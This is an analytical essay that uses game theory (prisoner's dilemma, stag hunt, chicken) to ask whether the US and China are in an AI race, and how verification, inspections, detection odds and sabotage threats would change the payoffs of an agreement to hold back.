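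The first revision depends on several kinds of catastrophe, including AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and a slow transfer of power from people to machines. Solving technical alignment would address only some of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that much safety research is useless to a developer that can't slow down, because finding out that a system is dangerous helps only if the developer can then hold it back.

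These arguments take up a large part of the paper, yet they leave the game unchanged because they lower only P. Lowering only P may be too cautious. A state that races alone also has less time for safety, so the same arguments should lower T as well. If each of the first two revisions lowered T by 1, T would fall to 2, and the game would already be a stag hunt with R still at 3.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that after the second revision, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It no longer strictly dominates, but it is still never worse than restraint. Their stag hunt therefore depends entirely on raising R from 3 to 5.

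They justify the higher R by the benefits that cooperation and perhaps deterrence could add, such as shared safety research, agreed rules and a lower risk of war. Not racing wouldn't by itself bring all of these benefits, so the final matrix describes two states that have some form of working cooperation available to them.

In a footnote, they raise the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, which could push P below S. The game would then be harmony with the final values of T and R, or chicken with their original values.

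### What the states could gain together

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, base their case for a stag hunt on the kind of good that AI is. They say that a race is a contest for something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. They see AI models as the reverse, because a company can shut out foreign users and one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. They describe the "stag" as both the benefits of commercial AI and the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as a crisis in which each side overestimates the threat from the other.

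These are reasons to think R is high, but not that it is higher than T. Two countries can run the same model without interfering with each other, but they can't each have military superiority over the other. If AI provides military superiority as well as useful software, T could still be higher than R.

*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) compares the contest to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts far ahead might want to run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each is as likely to die as to win. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States should race less as China catches up.

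The footrace shows that R is above P for evenly matched rivals, but this is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the agreement to cancel would hold depends on what a runner would do if the other stayed at the starting line. If the $50 million were still on offer, running would be safe and profitable.

Goldstein and Salib come closer to this question when they discuss contests with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before. They argue that even then, the first steps away from a tie are worth the least, and the rival can match them. This would keep T low for evenly matched states if the rival notices in time. If the first steps went unnoticed and led to larger ones, momentum would raise T instead.

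They propose a jointly run American and Chinese AI laboratory that would give both countries the most advanced systems at the same time. This would raise R, because both would get the economic and scientific benefits without the risk of being dominated. It would also lower T, but only while the joint laboratory stayed ahead of anything either country could build in secret.

### Would a lead be decisive?

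The result of the blog post's model depends heavily on the value of a lead. Suppose a lead is decisive only a quarter of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The expected gain from winning then falls to a quarter of W. If a disaster is as bad as a decisive win is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster reaches 20%, instead of 50%.

The main reason to expect a decisive lead is that AI could speed up its own development. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research. The leader could use its advantage to interfere with the other side's projects and build economic and then military superiority. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the early stages of this feedback loop may already be visible in coding agents'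 work for AI companies.

Even so, a leader might have to be a long way ahead to dominate its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast a state can make them.

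The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) likewise warns that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and AGI might not be a cost-effective way to do some important tasks. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

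Rivals may also catch up. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1, though Goldstein and Salib judged it a generation behind OpenAI's best. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had copied some of the model's abilities from an OpenAI model by training on its output. A state can also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where a company at the top level can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

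If catching up is easy, a lead is worth less and falling behind does less harm, so greed and fear both shrink. But the DeepSeek episode is weak evidence about a future breakout. It shows how quickly a company could match models that others had already released, while the most important models in a breakout might be secret ones used to help build their successors.

The risk of war could also keep T low. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly attacked the leader. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons an attack might not happen: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, an attack might not destroy the program, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. They add that a state might still take the risk if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. A lone racer would then be most likely to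 face an attack just as its lead was about to become decisive, unless it could hide its progress.

Overall, this evidence suggests that a small lead in today's AI is not decisive. We can infer much less from it about the value of a small lead once AI systems can do most AI research.

### How leaders judge the danger

The actual chance of disaster affects which game the states are playing only by shaping what their leaders believe. The blog post argues that most people with authority over AI already take the danger seriously enough for a stag hunt. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said it isn't zero.

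However, these are the heads of companies, and a treaty would be between governments. There is much less evidence about governments. The author mentions that Xi Jinping has referred to the risk of losing control of AI, but doesn't claim to know how much this means. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States would keep its lead over China.

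Trump's slogan could reflect a wish to dominate, a fear of being dominated, or both. In the first case, greed is probably positive. In the second, the United States could still be in a stag hunt. Even Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race, think its American supporters are mostly trying to prevent a rival's victory rather than expand American power.

The two countries' behaviour isn't much more informative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. As evidence, they cited governments' relatively low investment in the most advanced AI, researchers' continued movement between countries, and the free availability of many leading models. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still didn't appear determined to race to superintelligence.

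A state with the preferences of a stag hunt still races if it expects its rival to, and American leaders have said openly that they intend to win. Those preferences alone therefore wouldn't explain why China isn't racing, if it really isn't. More likely, its leaders don't expect superintelligence soon, or don't expect it to be decisive. The payoffs in these matrices would then describe beliefs that China's government might come to hold but doesn't hold now.

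Which game the two countries are playing also affects whether an American race would provoke a Chinese one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the United States could cause the race it fears by convincing China that superintelligence is decisive and that restraint is hopeless. The warning makes sense if China would otherwise show restraint. If China's greed were already positive and it understood the stakes, it would race whatever the United States did.

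### Asking leaders to rank the outcomes

Researchers could try to measure these preferences instead of inferring them from slogans. The psychologist Scott Plous did this for the nuclear arms race by surveying American senators, in work he brought together in a 1993 article. He asked them how desirable each of the four combinations of arming and disarming would be for the United States, and how desirable they thought Soviet leaders would find it.

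The senators tended to prefer mutual disarmament, but thought Soviet leaders would most like to arm while the United States disarmed. Plous called it a "perceptual dilemma" when both sides fit this pattern, each having the preferences of a stag hunt but believing that its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both then arm, and each takes the other's weapons as proof that its belief about its rival was right.

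Politicians may answer such surveys with whatever sounds best, and mutual disarmament sounds better than exploiting a rival. This bias would make a state look less greedy than it is, but it wouldn't as easily explain why people think so much worse of the other side.

Opinion polls about AI don't fill this gap. The blog post cites one in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, and another in which 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. These answers suggest that many people see a mutual race as dangerous, but they don't show how respondents would rank mutual restraint against an American lead over a restrained China.

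A survey modeled on Plous's would ask American and Chinese officials to rate all four outcomes, first for their own country and then as they think the other side would. It would also have to specify what restraint means, because an official might prefer a verified pause to an American lead but still prefer that lead to a pause nobody could check.

### Why promises reveal little

Even in a stag hunt, it may not help governments to tell each other what they intend to do, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. A state that plans to race still does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it means to keep the promise.

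In both the first and final matrices from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state that intends to race gains 2 by persuading its rival to hold back. In the first, a prisoner's dilemma, the racing state gets 4 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. In the final matrix, it gets 3 and 1.

A conditional promise, such as "we will pause if you do", has the same weakness. A state with stag hunt payoffs would mean it, but a state with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would also say it, hoping that its rival would pause first. The promise therefore gives the rival little reason to change its estimate of which kind of state it faces. This problem would disappear if a racing state did equally well whether or not its rival raced (T = P), as in the simplest version of Rousseau's story. But a state racing to superintelligence would almost certainly prefer its rival not to race.

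A country that wants its rivals to slow down could also be in either game, because it would benefit from slowing them in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Baliga and Sjöström showed with a model that talk can sometimes be informative. A rival learns more from a signal if sending it would hurt a government that planned to race. Such a government would lose very little by announcing support for a pause, but letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres could expose its plan.

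## Which safeguards work in which game

Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre reveals a government's plans and reduces what that government could gain by racing in secret. Mutual restraint can't last in a prisoner's dilemma unless something reduces that gain, whereas in a stag hunt the two states may only need more confidence in each other.

Reassurance is anything that makes a state more confident that its rival will hold back, without changing any payoffs. Enough reassurance can end a race in the first matrix, where the required trust is two thirds. It can't in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, because a state gains 1 by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back.

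Reassurance can also build on itself in a stag hunt. As one state grows more confident that the other will show restraint, it becomes more likely to show restraint itself, which gives the other more reason for confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, this process does not start unless the payoffs change or the states give enough weight to future retaliation.

### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an early list of five conditions that help AI developers cooperate. The paper is about companies that might skimp on safety to get ahead, but the conditions apply equally well to states. Jervis gave the same five in 1978, and each corresponds to one of the four payoffs or to p, the probability that the rival restrains.

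| Condition | What changes | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | p rises | no change | no change |
| Shared Upside | R rises | falls | no change |
| Low Exposure | S rises | no change | falls |
| Low Advantage | T falls | falls | no change |
| Shared Downside | P falls | no change | falls |

All five safeguards help in a stag hunt. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, only Shared Upside and Low Advantage can make mutual restraint an equilibrium, because only they reduce greed, the gain from defecting while the other side cooperates. Low Exposure and Shared Downside can at most turn the game into chicken.

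A single measure can meet several conditions. Askell and colleagues note that fines for neglecting safety create both Low Advantage and Shared Downside. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, a fine of 1.5 for racing would lower T to 3.5 and P to 0.5, turning the game into a stag hunt with a required trust of 50%.

They also say that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, but not the reverse. This is right but incomplete, because a measure that only just solves a prisoner's dilemma leaves the players in a stag hunt, where they still need to trust each other. Nobody can fine both the United States and China, so they would have to rely on their ability to observe and respond to each other's actions.

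### How detection changes the payoffs

As in the earlier example of secrecy, let d be the probability that a state notices its rival's secret racing in time to race too, so that both receive P. Racing alone is then worth (1 − d)T + dP on average, and restraining alone is worth (1 − d)S + dP. This gives

fear = (1 − d)(P − S)

greed = T − R − d(T − P)

Greed reaches zero when

d = (T − R) / (T − P)

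That is 1/3 when T = 5, R = 4 and P = 2. If higher stakes raise T to 20 and R to 8 while P stays at 2, it rises to 2/3. The table shows both cases, with S = 0.

| Chance of detection (d) | Greed if T = 5, R = 4 | Required trust | Greed if T = 20, R = 8 | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no level is enough | 12 | no level is enough |
| 1/3 | 0 | 100% | 6 | no level is enough |
| 1/2 | −0.5 | 67% | 3 | no level is enough |
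| 2/3 | −1 | 40% | 0 | 100% |
| 3/4 | −1.25 | 29% | −1.5 | 25% |

Monitoring that catches half of all violations would make restraint possible at the lower stakes but not at the higher stakes, even though mutual restraint is then worth twice as much to each state.

How far the required d rises depends on whether R grows along with T. If only T grows, the required d approaches 1. In the earlier example with k, R grows by 2 for every 3 that T grows, and the required d never exceeds 1/3.

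The threshold equals the minimum weight on the future in a repeated game, because a cheater gets a mix of T and P in both cases.

Even weak monitoring helps in a stag hunt. A 25% chance of detection lowers the required trust in the first matrix from 67% to 55%. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, racing remains the better choice under the same monitoring, however much the states trust each other.

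Katzke and Futerman write that verification, unlike a binding commitment, doesn't change the payoffs. This is true of the payoffs of the four outcomes, but verification does change the payoff a state can expect from cheating. They say neither state would cheat because cheating would be visible and would lead both to race. A state that expects this can't count on getting T.

People who demand extremely reliable verification may be implicitly assuming a prisoner's dilemma, but even a prisoner's dilemma doesn't always require it. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a monitored pause with illustrative payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6, and calculates that a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. Verification has to be nearly perfect only when T is very large compared with R.

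A safeguard can be strong enough to deter violations without reliably stopping them. At the 32% threshold, a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged its own interests, would get away with it 68% of the time.

### Late detection and false alarms

The calculation assumes that discovery wipes out the cheater's lead. If discovery comes too late for that, the cheater gets more than P even when its rival responds. In the example with T = 5, if late discovery leaves the cheater with 3 instead of 2, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If it leaves the cheater with 4 or more, no chance of detection is high enough, because even a cheater certain to be discovered does at least as well as it would by restraining.

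Even a state that quickly discovers a violation can be slow to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which AI chips themselves enforce the rules. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could break the agreement at once, while its rival might need time to disable the restrictions on its own chips.

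The time available to detect cheating can also shrink during an agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries keep adding computing power while they pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it catches up. If the trailing country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but two years in it would need only 5.7 months. The same monitoring's chance of exposing the cheating in time would fall from 32% to about 17%.

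The countries could monitor more closely, but neither will pay more for monitoring than R − P, its gain from cooperating. In the paper's example, monitoring the agreement becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Detection also won't deter cheating if the other state would rather not respond. A state that discovers cheating will join the race only if P is greater than S, that is, if its fear is positive. If a mutual race were worse for that state than falling behind, the cheater could expect to keep T even after being discovered. So the fear that makes states distrust each other in a stag hunt also makes their threats to retaliate believable.

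False alarms reduce the value of keeping an agreement. Suppose there is a probability f that two compliant states end up racing because of one. Mutual restraint is then worth (1 − f)R + fP, and the necessary chance of detection becomes

d = 1 − (1 − f)(R − P) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 2, a 10% chance of a false alarm raises the share of violations that must be caught for the agreement to hold from 33% to 40%. A system that catches 45% would still be good enough. If the states made it more sensitive, so that it caught 60% of violations but raised false alarms 45% of the time, it would need to catch 63%, and the agreement would fail.

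### What inspections give away

If better detection were always available, even enormous greed wouldn't rule out an agreement, because at d = 1 a cheater gets P however large T is. Coe and Vaynman (2019) reach the same conclusion in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, using a model in which one state may arm and another monitors it. They argue that the real obstacle is that monitoring also reveals other information. Inspectors who check for banned weapons may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how good the permitted weapons are.

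What inspectors learn makes the inspected state worse off if the agreement collapses into an arms race or a war, so restraint under inspection is worth less to that state. The information may also tempt the inspecting state to break the agreement. In the example with T = 5 and a 50% chance of detection, racing secretly is worth 3.5 and mutual restraint is worth 4. If the information raised the inspecting state's T above 6, that state would do better by racing.

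An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the state being monitored. Coe and Vaynman find that a stronger temptation to cheat requires closer monitoring. As the temptation grows, the monitoring needed to deter cheating can exceed what the state can safely accept, and then no level of inspection works.

In one of their cases, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This obstruction made other countries suspicious, which contributed to the 2003 war.

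The United States and the Soviet Union did better with intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed anytime, anywhere inspections. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. The treaty that followed included a narrower method. A sensor outside a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

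Whether AI is more like the missiles or Iraq's weapons depends partly on how it develops. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would need data centres so large that a rival could see them from outside without learning many secrets. They suggest that states keep these facilities separate from those that run military AI. But they concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

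### Threatening to sabotage a racing project

A state could also make racing less attractive by threatening to disable a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this is already the default situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The measures they describe escalate from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. They doubt voluntary pauses can work, because militaries want the capabilities a pause would forbid.

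The threat of sabotage lowers T, since a state that races alone may lose its project. It also lowers P, since states that both race may sabotage each other, and it can raise S by giving a restrained state a way to stop its rival. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and R = 4, if sabotage succeeded half the time and left the racing state with 1, racing alone would be worth 3 on average, and greed (T − R) would be −1.

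The main objection to sabotage is that it could lead to war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how states might escalate from cyberattacks to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Even states that don't race are at risk, because a government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project. If a war were worth −50 to each state, a 4% chance of one starting by mistake would reduce the value of mutual restraint from 4 to about 1.8, which is less than the 2 each state would get from a mutual race without sabotage.

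Hendrycks and his coauthors propose ways to reduce this risk, such as building data centres far from cities, making clear in advance how responses would escalate, and using inspections to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Inspections would bring back the problem of secrets. The researchers suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out inspections and report only whether a site complies, much like the sensor at the missile factory, but they call this speculative.

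### Two ways to misjudge the game

A government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will race, and a rival that expects this will race too, so each state gets P when it could have had R. If a government instead mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, it may rely on reassurance and hold back while its rival races. In that case it gets S when it could have had P.

An avoidable race therefore costs each state R − P, and misplaced trust costs the trusting state P − S. Suppose a government expects its rival to race if it races itself, but isn't sure whether the rival would match its restraint. Restraint is the better choice if its confidence that the rival would do so is at least

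(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − P))

The table starts from R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0 and changes the stakes in different ways.

| Change in the stakes | Cost of an avoidable race | Cost of misplaced trust | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Every payoff is ten times as large | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Falling behind is worse (S = −7) | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| A mutual race is worse (P = 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 13% |
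| Mutual restraint is better (R = 8) | 6 | 2 | 25% |

T doesn't affect the loss from misplaced trust or the loss from an avoidable race. A higher T makes the rival more likely to exploit restraint, but it doesn't make exploitation worse for the victim unless S also falls. In the RAND model of an AI race, a larger first-mover advantage raises both greed and fear, so misplaced trust becomes more likely and more harmful. Greater shared harm from an accident increases only the loss from an avoidable race. People who stress the danger of falling behind and those who stress the danger of an accident may therefore disagree about which mistake to risk, even if they agree about how likely the rival is to show restraint.

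The mistakes also differ in how easily a government can discover them. A government that trusts a greedy rival will probably discover its mistake, though perhaps too late. A government that races against a rival that is only afraid may never discover its mistake, because the rival's response looks like the greed the government expected.

Verification makes it less important to know whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. If S, the payoff for cooperating with a rival that cheats, is −7, a 75% chance of detecting cheating in time cuts the expected loss from misplaced trust from 9 to 2.25. The confidence in the rival needed to justify cooperating then falls from 82% to 53%. If T, the rival's payoff for cheating a cooperator, is 5, the same monitoring also removes its reason to cheat.

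But designing every agreement for a prisoner's dilemma could block an agreement when the game is really a stag hunt. The inspections needed to deter a greedy rival may reveal more than a frightened one can accept, even though lighter monitoring would have been enough in a stag hunt.
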